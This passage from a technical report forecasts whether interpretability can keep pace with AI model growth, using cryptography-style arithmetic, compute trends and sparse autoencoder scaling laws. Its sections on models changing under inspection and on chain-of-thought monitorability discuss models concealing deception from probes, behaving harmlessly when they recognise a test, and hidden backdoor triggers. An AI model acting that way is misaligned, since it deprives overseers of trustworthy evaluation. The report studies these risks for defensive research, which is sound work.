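The formula also rests on two assumptions that could fail. One is that the work follows a power law. It could instead grow exponentially with model size, just as cryptographers design ciphers so that the work of breaking them grows exponentially with key length. If the work doubled with every additional 10 billion parameters, and the company's models grew from 10 billion to 20, 40, 80 and 160 billion, the work would double once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in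 the fourth. Capacity growing at a steady rate could not keep up.

The other assumption is that each factor in C speeds up all of the work. If people still have to do a tenth of the work by hand, automating the rest makes the analysis at most ten times faster, a gain of about 3.3 bits.

### What can change the exponent

Some methods come with a formula for the compute they need. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, a method for finding the connections between neurons that produce a behaviour. The compute it needs is roughly proportional to the square of the number of places examined times the square of the model's width. If researchers examine every layer, the number of places grows in proportion to the number of layers. A language model's parameter count is roughly proportional to its number of layers times its width squared.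 For this method, α is therefore 1 if developers only widen their models, about 2 if they only add layers, and 4/3 if they do both in proportion. These exponents describe the compute needed to find a circuit, and meeting an assurance level could take more.

A better method can lower α itself. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output, over random inputs, of multilayer perceptrons, which are simple networks made only of stacked layers of neurons. The usual way is to run many inputs through the network and average the outputs. They instead used the weights to calculate how the distribution of the activations changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs.

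For a network of width n and a permitted error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided ε shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. A network of fixed depth has about n² parameters, so saving a factor of n lowers α by 0.5. For example, if ε shrinks as 1/n, α falls from 2 to 1.5. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithms beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

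These networks were untrained, with random weights, so the result doesn't give a value of α for language models. It does show that E leaves out one kind of progress. In the company's case, lowering α by a half adds half a bit every year.

The closest thing to a published criterion for keeping pace is the "train and explain" conjecture in *Competing with sampling*, also from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI alignment. Under this conjecture, every training procedure has a matching procedure that builds an explanation of the model during training and takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. If this is true, a developer could keep pace by spending a fixed share of its training budget on explanation. When developers increase training text in proportion to model size N, training compute grows as N², so α could be as high as 2 without the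 developer falling behind.

If explaining a model takes as many resources as training it, the centre calls this an "alignment tax of 100%", which it considers a small burden for avoiding catastrophe. The explanation might be as large as the model and just as unreadable to people. An algorithm would use it to estimate how often the model behaves catastrophically. The conjecture is unproven, and the centre has no formal definition of the "mechanistic" reasoning it requires.

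### Matching the quantities

| Cryptography | Interpretability | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Key length | Model size, N | Users lengthen keys for protection, while developers enlarge models for capability |
| Work to break a key | Work to reach the assurance level, W | Both depend on the best method available |
| Attackers' computing per dollar | Hardware price-performance, H | Nearly identical |
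| Attackers' budgets | Interpretability budget, B | Users guess at attackers' budgets, while developers set their own |
| Progress in cryptanalysis | Method efficiency, E, and any fall in α | Both can jump without warning |
| No separate term | Automation, A | Searching for keys takes little human labour |
| Year until which a secret must last | Date by which the analysis must be ready | Attackers can work on a stored file for years, while analysts should finish before release |
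| Trust in DES until 1982 | An analysis that people agree to trust | No agreed counterpart exists |

Cryptography and interpretability are similar enough that the same arithmetic can be used for both. Whether the results are meaningful for interpretability depends on some differences that can't be shown in a table.

### Caution runs the other way

Lenstra and Verheul can safely underestimate the work needed to break a key, because they want that work to be infeasible. An interpretability forecaster wants the work to be feasible, so underestimating it is dangerous. For example, Lenstra and Verheul leave the memory needs of factoring out of their formula, partly because the omission can at worst make factoring look too easy and the recommended keys too long. Ignoring the memory needed to store a model's activations would make interpretability look too easy. A cautious interpretability forecast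 can use the same formula, but it has to overestimate W and underestimate C.

The reversal also helps interpreters. If a tool demonstrably reaches the assurance level, W is no higher than the work that tool requires, and a better secret tool would only mean that W is lower. By contrast, a cryptographer can't treat the best public attack as the limit, because someone may have a better one in secret. The interpreter's bound holds only for models of the size on which someone has tried the tool.

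### The price of an extra bit

Cryptography works because it favors the defender, the security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* (June 2026). Adding one bit to a key slightly increases the defender's work and doubles the attacker's. Doubling the key length roughly doubles the defender's work at most, but increases the attacker's exponentially. He writes that computer security in general is "much more balanced", with attackers and defenders in a fast arms race where the advantage can change sides overnight.

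A user who distrusts a forecast about ciphers can switch from a 128-bit key to a 256-bit one and barely notice the difference. Interpreters have no known way to add margin so easily. To gain ten more bits, an interpreter needs about a thousand times the capacity, a much smaller model or a lower standard. The formula still works, but achievable margins will be thin, and an error of a few bits that a cryptographer could easily absorb might use up all of an interpreter's margin.

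High standards are expensive in ordinary software too. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le et al., 2025) cites estimates of 15 to 50 bugs per thousand lines in average professional code. NASA gets the rate down to 0.01 for one 400,000-line program, at about $30 million a year.

An example in *Competing with sampling* suggests how knowing a model's structure might give interpreters an advantage over random testing. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three independent conditions hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. A tester would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see a single catastrophe. An interpreter who knows from the model's structure that the conditions are independent can measure the probability of each one separately, with about three million inputs in total, and multiply the results. A fourth such condition would add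 about a million inputs to the interpreter's total but multiply the tester's by a million. This is the same kind of imbalance as Schneier's, but it favours the interpreter. However, the interpreter must first find the conditions and establish that they are independent, and nobody knows how much work that would take in a language model.

### Knowing when the work is finished

Multiplying the claimed prime factors of an RSA number immediately shows whether they are correct, whereas an explanation of a model can pass its tests and still be wrong.

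In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, meaning every part of the network that might compute XOR on its own. Many circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit allowed several interpretations. They then proposed two different algorithms for computing XOR and tested whether changing a step in the algorithm had the same effect as changing the matching neurons. Each algorithm matched perfectly at several locations in the network.

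*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time reported brain regions that predicted social emotions. Similarly, interpretability methods such as probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

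Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it lets people predict or control the behaviour. This is reasonable for finding flaws, but only within the range of inputs tested. XOR has four possible inputs, so an explanation that is correct for all four covers everything the network does. A language model has far more inputs than anyone can try. Two explanations could make the same predictions for every tested prompt about Dallas but different predictions for prompts that contain a date, which is where the Houston trigger is.

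This difference weakens the method most. If nobody can tell whether an analysis has reached the assurance level, W can't be measured, and the effort needed to produce a plausible explanation is a poor substitute because it may be far lower than W. The remedy is to use models whose flaws somebody already knows. In a planted-flaw test, one team trains a flaw into a model, and analysts who don't know what it is try to find it. Their answer is almost as easy to check as the factors of a number.

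Planted flaws let analysts estimate W, but testing with them also increases W. To be 95% confident that they find at least 95% of flaws of some kind, analysts would have to find 59 planted ones in a row. To be equally confident that they find at least 99%, they would have to find 299 in a row. The method works only for the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

### No equivalent of DES

Most users could relate to the security DES offered, often because their own company had relied on it, so Lenstra and Verheul chose it as their benchmark. The cost of attacking it was also well known. Interpretability has no standard model with a standard set of flaws and a known cost of finding them.

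W₀ is unknown because there is no benchmark, but the formula for ΔM does not include it. A forecaster can therefore work out whether the margin is growing without knowing whether it is above zero. The benefit is limited, because measuring α also requires analysts to reach the same assurance level on models of several sizes. Researchers could collect the missing data, for example by planting the same flaws in open models of different sizes and publishing the computing and labour needed to find 95% of them.

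The security researcher Nicholas Carlini gives a reason to expect difficulties even then. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, he describes a decade of work on images altered slightly to fool a classifier. The field had an exact goal, to give the altered image its original label, and Carlini says he can tell within two days whether a proposed defence works. Yet after more than 9,000 papers it had made very limited progress. One defence presented at a leading security conference appeared almost perfect in its authors' evaluation. Carlini changed one character of the attack code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

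He expects alignment to be harder, because nobody can write down a function that equals 1 exactly when a model gives instructions for building a bomb. Planted flaws avoid some of this difficulty, since the team that plants a flaw can define it exactly. But a benchmark built this way would measure how well analysts find well-defined flaws, and the most worrying flaws may not be well defined.

### Models that change under inspection

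Developers can retrain a model after analysts have examined it, whereas an RSA number stays the same while people try to factor it. Suppose a developer penalises a model in training whenever a probe detects signs of deception. Training can reduce the penalty either by removing the deception or by changing the activations so that the probe no longer detects it. In the second case, W rises even though the model has not grown.

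The worst case also comes from cryptography. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* points out that most cryptographers believe in indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that no observer with realistic computing power can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. If someone could scramble a model's weights this way, studying the finished model would be hopeless, in the sense that W would grow faster than any power of N and no value of α would describe it. The centre plans to watch training and record structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. That would require a different forecast, based on how much work it takes to monitor training.

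The method fails in this worst case, so it matters how often models come close to it. The disagreement over whether AI safety resembles security is partly about how often this happens. *AI safety and the security mindset* quotes Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, as saying that every alignment problem is a security problem and vice versa. One of his reasons is that if a serious failure could arise naturally, an adversary will probably engineer it first. Carlini defends adversarial thinking as a way to estimate the true worst case, since a failure that a determined attacker can't produce won't happen by chance either. Williams-King and colleagues add that malware often checks whether it is running on an analyst's virtual machine and behaves harmlessly if so. A model that recognised a test could do the same.

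*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), however, separates accidental failures, such as software bugs and badly specified objectives, from deliberate attacks, and argues that they need different methods. Training adjusts parameters to improve a score, so it does not act as an adversary to an analyst's tools unless the score depends on them. A spam filter that stops 99% of spam soon gets worse because spammers study what gets through, but an interpretability tool that works on 99% of ordinary models has no such opponent and should keep working until developers change how they train.

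The objection seems right for most models, and it favours the forecast because it means that W depends mainly on size and method. It fails when someone has hidden a flaw on purpose, when developers have trained against the tool, or when the model has learned to conceal what it is doing. Forecasters therefore need to measure W₀ and α separately for ordinary and concealed flaws.

Removing an assumption can also protect against concealment better than a bigger margin does. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) uses the example of a password file. An ordinarily careful engineer keeps adding barriers around the file, while someone with a security mindset redesigns the system to check passwords without storing them, and so no longer has to assume that nobody can read the file. Similarly, a developer could reserve some interpretability tools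 for the final audit and never use them in training. Analysts would then not have to assume that their tools can still reveal flaws in a model trained against them.

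## How fast the models to be interpreted are growing

Two of the growth rates in the formula for the interpretability margin don't depend on interpretability research: g_H, for the computing that a dollar buys, and g_N, for the number of parameters in the subject model. Outsiders can measure g_H fairly well. But leading companies rarely disclose how large their models are, so outsiders mostly have to infer g_N from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

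### Training compute and its price

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) dashboard, last updated on November 5. In the units of the margin formula, this is 2.3 doublings a year, with an interval of 2.0 to 2.6.

Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, which makes g_H about 0.58. That is slightly slower than the 18-month doubling Lenstra and Verheul assumed. But performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so a forecast for a single year could be well off even if the average rate is right.

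Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying this by 1.49, the yearly growth in compute per dollar, gives 5.2, which is close to the measured growth in compute. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You found that company-wide compute spending was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. A company that gave interpretability a fixed share of such spending would have a g_B of about 1.6 to 2.0, at least for the part of the budget that buys computing.

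This pace may not last. Developers have made their training runs about 1.4 times as long each year, and Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, growth would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Chip supply is another constraint. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, and the leading companies have increased their computing power faster than that by taking a larger share. Epoch AI points out that once these companies hold much of the world's computing power, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the total grows.

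Almost none of the data behind the fivefold figure comes from the companies. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no directly reported training compute for any of the leading models. Outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and half of all models have no estimate, including nearly all the leading ones of the past year. According to Our World in Data, Epoch AI may estimate compute by counting operations from a model's known design and quantity of training text, or by working from the chips, training time or budget. Sometimes it has only the model's benchmark scores, which are the weakest basis because using them assumes that compute can be inferred from performance.

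For a single model, a 30-fold error equals about two years of growth. Random errors mostly cancel when researchers fit a trend to many models over six years, so the fivefold rate is more reliable than any single estimate. The missing models are a bigger problem because they are the newest, so growth could have slowed or sped up in 2026 without outsiders being able to tell.

### From compute to parameters

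In training, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token of text. If T is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then

T ≈ 6 · N · D

With a fixed amount of training compute T, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the best predictions for that compute. Under this split, the number of parameters N and the amount of training text D grow in roughly equal proportion, so N grows roughly as the square root of T.

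Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the developer has five times the compute a year later and splits the increase equally between parameters and tokens, each grows by a factor of √5, or about 2.24. The next model then has 224 billion parameters and is trained on 4.5 trillion tokens. After three years of such growth, the model has 1.1 trillion parameters. In this simple case, the parameter count N grows about 2.2 times a year and g_N is 1.16. The interval for compute growth implies that N grows 2.0 to 2.4 times a year. Cheaper hardware alone offsets half of the resulting growth in work if the scaling exponent α is 1, and a quarter if α is 2.

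Developers have often departed from this rule. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably about ten times larger than some of its successors. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet around 400 billion, although it didn't expect models to keep shrinking. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company with many users may prefer to train one on far more text than the rule suggests.

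A common design, mixture of experts, also loosens the link. It replaces the block of neurons in each layer with many smaller blocks, the experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Total parameters include every expert, while active parameters are only those used on a given token. Compute depends on active parameters, so the square-root rule applies to those, and developers can add experts with little effect on T. ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape* gives disclosed sizes for DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters, 37 billion active) and Kimi K2 (1 trillion, 32 billion active). Digital Applied (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, from April 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active. Its active share is 3.1%, compared with 28% for Mixtral 8x22B, a leading open model of 2024.

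Both active and total parameter counts matter for interpretability. The compute needed to run the model and collect activations is proportional to the active parameters, but any expert can contain a flaw. In the Houston example, the date might cause the model to route some tokens to experts that the ordinary prompt never uses. An analyst who wants to rule out such triggers must consider every expert, so total parameters are the safer choice for N.

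Compute can also grow while both counts stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to success. This takes a lot of compute and changes the parameters, but adds none. Suppose a developer who previously used no reinforcement learning increases training compute fivefold and spends half of the new total on it. Compute for learning from text then rises only 2.5-fold, and the square-root rule gives a model 1.6 times larger instead of 2.2. Longer reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, adds compute each time someone uses the model. Some designs also pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra works this way.

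The available estimates of g_N therefore differ widely:

| Basis | Growth per year | Doublings per year | Growth over three years | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root rule with fivefold compute | 2.2× | 1.16 | 11× | Inferred |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4-Pro, total parameters | 1.9× | 0.94 | 7× | Disclosed, one developer |
| DeepSeek V3 to V4-Pro, active parameters | 1.2× | 0.30 | 1.9× | Disclosed, one developer |
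| Omdia, frontier models since 2021 | 1.05× | 0.07 | 1.2× | Analysts' estimate |

The DeepSeek rates come from two models released 16 months apart. The lowest estimate is from the analyst firm Omdia, reported in BizTechReports' *Frontier AI model growth slows as "small" models scale up* (2026). If α is 1, using the top row instead of the bottom one changes the margin by 3.3 bits after three years, more than the company's whole starting margin in the earlier example.

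Omdia's figure is probably too low for a forecast that starts now, because an average since 2021 includes the years when frontier models shrank. Outsiders' guesses for the largest closed models of 2026 go as high as about ten trillion parameters, but they are based on indirect evidence, such as how many obscure facts a model can recall. If they are right, the largest models have grown about fivefold since GPT-4, or 1.7 times a year. A cautious interpretability forecast should overestimate the work, so it is reasonable to use 2.2 times a year as the default for N and 1.7 as an alternative.

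Even with an accurate N, the formula for W would miss any extra work created by training that adds no parameters. A year of reinforcement learning, for example, can teach a model new skills, and perhaps new flaws, without changing N. A forecaster who suspects that difficulty depends on training rather than size could replace N with training compute, which would double the growth rate from 1.16 to 2.3. The scaling exponent would then have to be measured again, against training compute.

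### More models and more versions

Growth in N mainly increases the work needed for a one-off analysis, such as training a sparse autoencoder on a new model. Analysts may have to repeat at least part of that work for each model and version, so the number of releases also matters. If every release needs a full analysis, yearly work is the number of releases that year times W, and the yearly change in the margin falls by the growth rate of releases.

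The growth rate depends on which models need analysing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that about 30 notable models would have been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030. The first such model was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) made a similar forecast of 45 to 148 by the end of 2028. Under Epoch's central projection, a regulator that required an analysis of every model above this threshold would see its workload grow by about 0.9 doublings a year from the increase in the number of models alone.

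More models exceed a fixed compute threshold each year partly because the largest training runs keep growing. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run has grown by only 11% a year since 2010, or 0.15 doublings a year. In a forecast about the most capable models, growth in the number of new base models is therefore a small term compared with α · g_N.

These counts leave out versions made by training an existing model further. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because developers made R1 from V3, even though the further training produced a reasoning model. An analyst who had ruled out the Houston flaw in V3 could not assume that R1 was free of it. Analyzing a new version could take almost no work or nearly as much as analyzing a new model, depending on how much of the old analysis carries over, which is an empirical question.

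Open models exist in far more versions than anyone could analyse individually. The sharing site Hugging Face hosts over two million models, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which covers 851,000 of them, found a 17-fold increase in average size and a decline in disclosure about training data. Most of these models are small, so the increase is weak evidence about g_N at the frontier. The decline in disclosure makes analysis harder, since training data offers clues about where to look for flaws.

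### Longer runs and more of them

Monitoring a model in use takes compute for every token it processes. A probe adds very little per token, while a tool that translates activations into English with networks as large as the subject model adds a great deal. With either tool, an agent that works for ten hours produces roughly ten times as much to check as one that works for an hour, even if the model has not changed. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, says agents are taking on long, multi-step tasks with growing autonomy.

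The supply of computing roughly indicates how fast this volume could rise. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew much faster than its raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. If developers used all the new capacity for agents like those of the year before, the number of tokens to monitor would double 2.2 times a year, almost twice the default for g_N. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly two billion on the number of agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

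Monitoring tools run on the same chips as the agents, however, and may gain from the same improvements. If a monitor always uses 5% as much compute as the agent it watches, that percentage stays the same however many agents there are. The volume of tokens becomes a problem when monitoring a token starts to take more compute relative to producing it, or when a person has to review what the monitor flags. If a monitor flags one run in a thousand, 4.6 times as many runs means 4.6 times as many cases for people to review.

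### Reasoning that models no longer write out

For the past few years, developers have had an easy substitute for interpretability, which is to have another AI model check a reasoning model's written steps, known as its chain of thought, for signs of trouble. On the Dallas question, for example, the reasoning model might write the word "Texas" in its steps. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that this substitute is becoming less dependable.

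The UK AI Security Institute found in pre-deployment tests of frontier models that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent's misbehaviour were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale towards more intelligent systems, though they call their measures imperfect proxies.

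This trend most directly increases the computation needed to monitor each token, because a monitor that can't rely on the text has to examine activations as well. Someone must also build and check a tool that reads those activations, and repeat some of that work if further training changes them. None of this requires N to grow. If an analysis used to reach its assurance level partly by reading the chain of thought, W rises when that text becomes less informative.

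No growth rate in bits per year exists for this effect. draganover argues that all leading developers should publish, as OpenAI has, how well their base models predict text and the length of the tasks their finished models can do without written reasoning. Prediction improves fairly regularly with training compute, so a forecaster could use these figures from several companies to relate the decline of written reasoning to the fivefold trend.

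## What it costs to break a model into features

A forecaster needs a value for the scaling exponent α to convert growth in model size into growth in work. No one appears to have measured α at a fixed assurance level. But researchers have measured the resources needed to train sparse autoencoders, which is a large part of the work, and their results allow a rough estimate.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary

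Researchers pick a layer of the subject model, run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations at every token. Each activation is a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. In the TopK design, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used at OpenAI, the autoencoder then computes

z = TopK(W_enc · (x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_pre

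and training adjusts its parameters to make the squared difference ‖x − x̂‖² as small as possible. The symbols are:

- x is the recorded activation, and x̂ is the reconstruction.
- W_enc is the encoder, a table of weights that gives each of the n latents a score.
- TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero.
- z is the resulting list of n numbers, at most k of which are not zero.
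- W_dec is the dictionary, which holds one direction of d numbers for each latent.
- b_pre is a learned offset.

With a million latents and k set to 32, the encoder scores every latent at the final "is" of the Dallas prompt and keeps 32, perhaps including one for Texas. The decoder multiplies each kept latent's direction by its score and adds up the results. If the sum is close to x, those 32 latents are a short description of what the layer represents at that point. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so researchers have to check afterwards whether a latent means anything to a person.

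Large dictionaries also tend to fill with dead latents, which Gao and colleagues define as latents that have not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died in their tests. They prevented most of this by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and by training the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. They also note that a 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had only 12 million live latents. If this is the dictionary behind Amodei's "over 30 million features", it covered about 1%, rather than 3%, of the billion concepts he says may exist.

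### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

Gao and colleagues made the first detailed scaling measurements on GPT-4, then a frontier model. Their largest autoencoder had 16 million latents, 7% of them dead. They trained it on 40 billion tokens of activations from a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network.

To measure how much the dictionary missed, the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at that layer with the reconstructions and ran the rest of the model. It then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The missing part was substantial, since a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 17 months at the current growth rate of fivefold a year.

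The same autoencoder scored 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from the reconstruction with the damage from setting the whole layer to zero. Zeroing the layer harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well, so such scores could mislead anyone setting an assurance level. Gao and colleagues also found that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still activated on text that didn't fit a single concept.

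### How slowly the error falls

From smaller dictionaries trained on the same layer until they stopped improving, Gao and colleagues fitted a law for the reconstruction error:

L(n,k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 1 is what one gets by always guessing the average activation. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and the second doesn't depend on n at all. For k = 32, the law becomes

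L(n,32) ≈ 1.49 · n^(−0.163) + 0.20

Halving the first term requires 2^(1/0.163), or about 70, times as many latents. Compute grows faster than the number of latents, n. The encoder scores every latent on every token, so the compute per token is proportional to n, and the number of tokens needed grew as about n^0.65. Total compute therefore grows as about n^1.65, so 70 times as many latents require roughly 1,100 times the compute.

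| Latents | Error that more latents can remove | Total error | Training compute, relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.16 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 16 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | about 100 |
| 1.1 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | about 110,000 |

The last row is far outside the measured range, and even the 16-million-latent run stopped before converging because OpenAI's team ran out of compute. The extrapolation may also be too optimistic. Gao and colleagues point out that the number of tokens can't keep growing as n^0.65 forever, because each latent would eventually be trained on almost no examples. If tokens had to grow in proportion to n, halving the first term would take about 4,900 times the compute.

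*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a small independent study using numerical summaries of scientific abstracts, found similar exponents, with error falling as n^(−0.12) to n^(−0.18), depending on k. The study also fitted error directly against compute, without requiring convergence. By that fit, halving the error takes between about 75 and 550 times the compute. Stopping training early takes less compute, but Gao and colleagues consider it hard to justify for autoencoders, because the goal is good latents and low error is only a means to get them.

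### What a bigger dictionary leaves behind

The 0.20 in the formula is a floor. If the law holds, no dictionary, however large, can bring the error below it at k = 32, so an analyst who starts at a total error of 0.36 can't halve it by enlarging the dictionary. Raising k, the number of active latents, to 128 lowers the floor only to 0.18, and describing each activation then takes 128 latents instead of 32.

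Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on the error, since a large enough dictionary could in principle hold a separate entry for every activation. But the scaling law fit much better when they included one. Their explanation is that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to noise. On pure random noise they measured an exponent of about −0.04, so halving the error takes about 34 million times as many latents, which looks like a floor over any practical range.

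*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation, based on geometry. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation with a few straight directions, which works badly where the activations lie on a curved surface. The paper analysed 844 autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In an experiment with 150 artificial surfaces, a surface's number of dimensions mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while its curvature mainly determined how much error remained at the largest dictionary size. The autoencoders reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

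The results for real layers suggest that OpenAI's choice of layer made the method look better than it would have at most other layers. The rate at which extra latents help is low in the middle layers and peaks around five-sixths of the way through the model, where it comes within 0.03 of the GPT-4 exponent. A forecaster who applies the GPT-4 law to every layer would probably underestimate the work. However, the Gemma autoencoders' training budgets varied with their size, so these exponents describe those particular dictionaries, not what full training would achieve.

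### Features that absorb latents

A falling error is useful to an analyst only if the new latents reveal new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) describes how new latents could lower the error without revealing new features.

In the simplest case, every feature is either present or absent, and one latent can represent each. An autoencoder with n latents then does best by learning the n most common features, so a larger dictionary captures rarer ones. But some features vary continuously. A model might, for example, represent the time of day as a position on a circle. Such a set of positions is called a manifold. Michaud and colleagues trained small autoencoders on points from a circle and found that extra latents kept reducing the error slightly by dividing the circle into ever smaller arcs. Dozens of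 latents could therefore represent one circle without revealing anything new.

Whether this matters depends on two rates. Suppose the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^(−(1+a)), and a manifold's error falls as m^(−b) when it is given m latents. If b is larger than a, extra latents on a manifold soon bring little benefit, and the number of features found grows in proportion to the total number of latents, n. If b is smaller than a, the number found grows only as n^((1+b)/(1+a)). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, ten times as many latents find about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million latents found just 3 million features.

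Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real autoencoders behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests otherwise. Real features vary in strength, which turns a circle into a ring with some thickness. On data like that, autoencoders stopped at about two latents per dimension. A finely divided manifold would also produce many live latents pointing in nearly the same direction, but they found few of these in dictionaries for Gemma 2. The 3 million is best treated as a reason to be cautious about counting latents.

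Even without manifolds, flaws that depend on rare features are hard to find because dictionaries tend to learn common features first. The Houston trigger is rare, so it adds almost nothing to the average error, and training puts little pressure on the autoencoder to assign it a latent. With a = 0.5, reaching features ten times rarer takes 4.6 times as many latents. A latent that responded to a trigger only once in 50 million tokens would usually count as dead under OpenAI's definition, and training would push it toward representing something else.

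### How much data a dictionary needs

Activations take up so much space that storing them is often a bottleneck. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) tested in November how many distinct activations an autoencoder needs if it can see each one repeatedly. They trained autoencoders with 16,000 to 128,000 latents on activations from the middle of Llama-3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They varied the number of distinct training examples while keeping the total fixed.

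Quality rose quickly with the number of distinct activations and then levelled off, so Koriagin and colleagues could cut storage by a factor of 8 to 64 with almost no loss of quality. For the smallest dictionary and the longest training, 20 million activations did nearly as well as 1.28 billion, and storage fell from 9.5 tebibytes to 153 gibibytes. But each doubling of the dictionary doubled the number of distinct activations needed, up to 160 million for 128,000 latents. In the margin formula, the saving is a gain in method efficiency, E, but the amount of data needed still grows with dictionary size.

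The saving in compute is smaller than the saving in storage because the subject model produces fewer activations, but the autoencoder still trains on as many examples as before. For the 128,000-latent dictionary, running all of Llama on a token takes about 16 billion operations, and training the dictionary on that token's activation takes 1 to 6 billion, depending on how well the software exploits sparsity. Reusing each activation eight times would therefore reduce total compute by a factor of about three to six. This estimate comes from operation counts, since Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time.

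Their measure of quality is also an average, so it can miss rare flaws. As they point out, a feature with frequency p is missing from U independent samples with probability (1 − p)^U, and repeating those samples doesn't add it. A trigger that appears once in 100 million tokens would turn up about 13 times among 1.28 billion activations, but there is an 82% chance that a set of 20 million wouldn't contain it at all. An analyst looking for such triggers therefore can't reduce the number of distinct activations that far.

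### From one layer to all of them

The work of building a complete set of dictionaries has three parts, which grow at different rates. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, trained with 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, has 80 layers and a width of 10,000. Analysts want a dictionary the size of OpenAI's, with 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. For each token, running a model takes about two operations per parameter, and training a dictionary takes at least two per latent per unit of width.

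| Part of the work | Operations | Share of the model's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model to collect activations | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.7% |
| Training the dictionary for one layer | 1.3 × 10²² | 1.1% |
| Training dictionaries for all 80 layers | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 85% |

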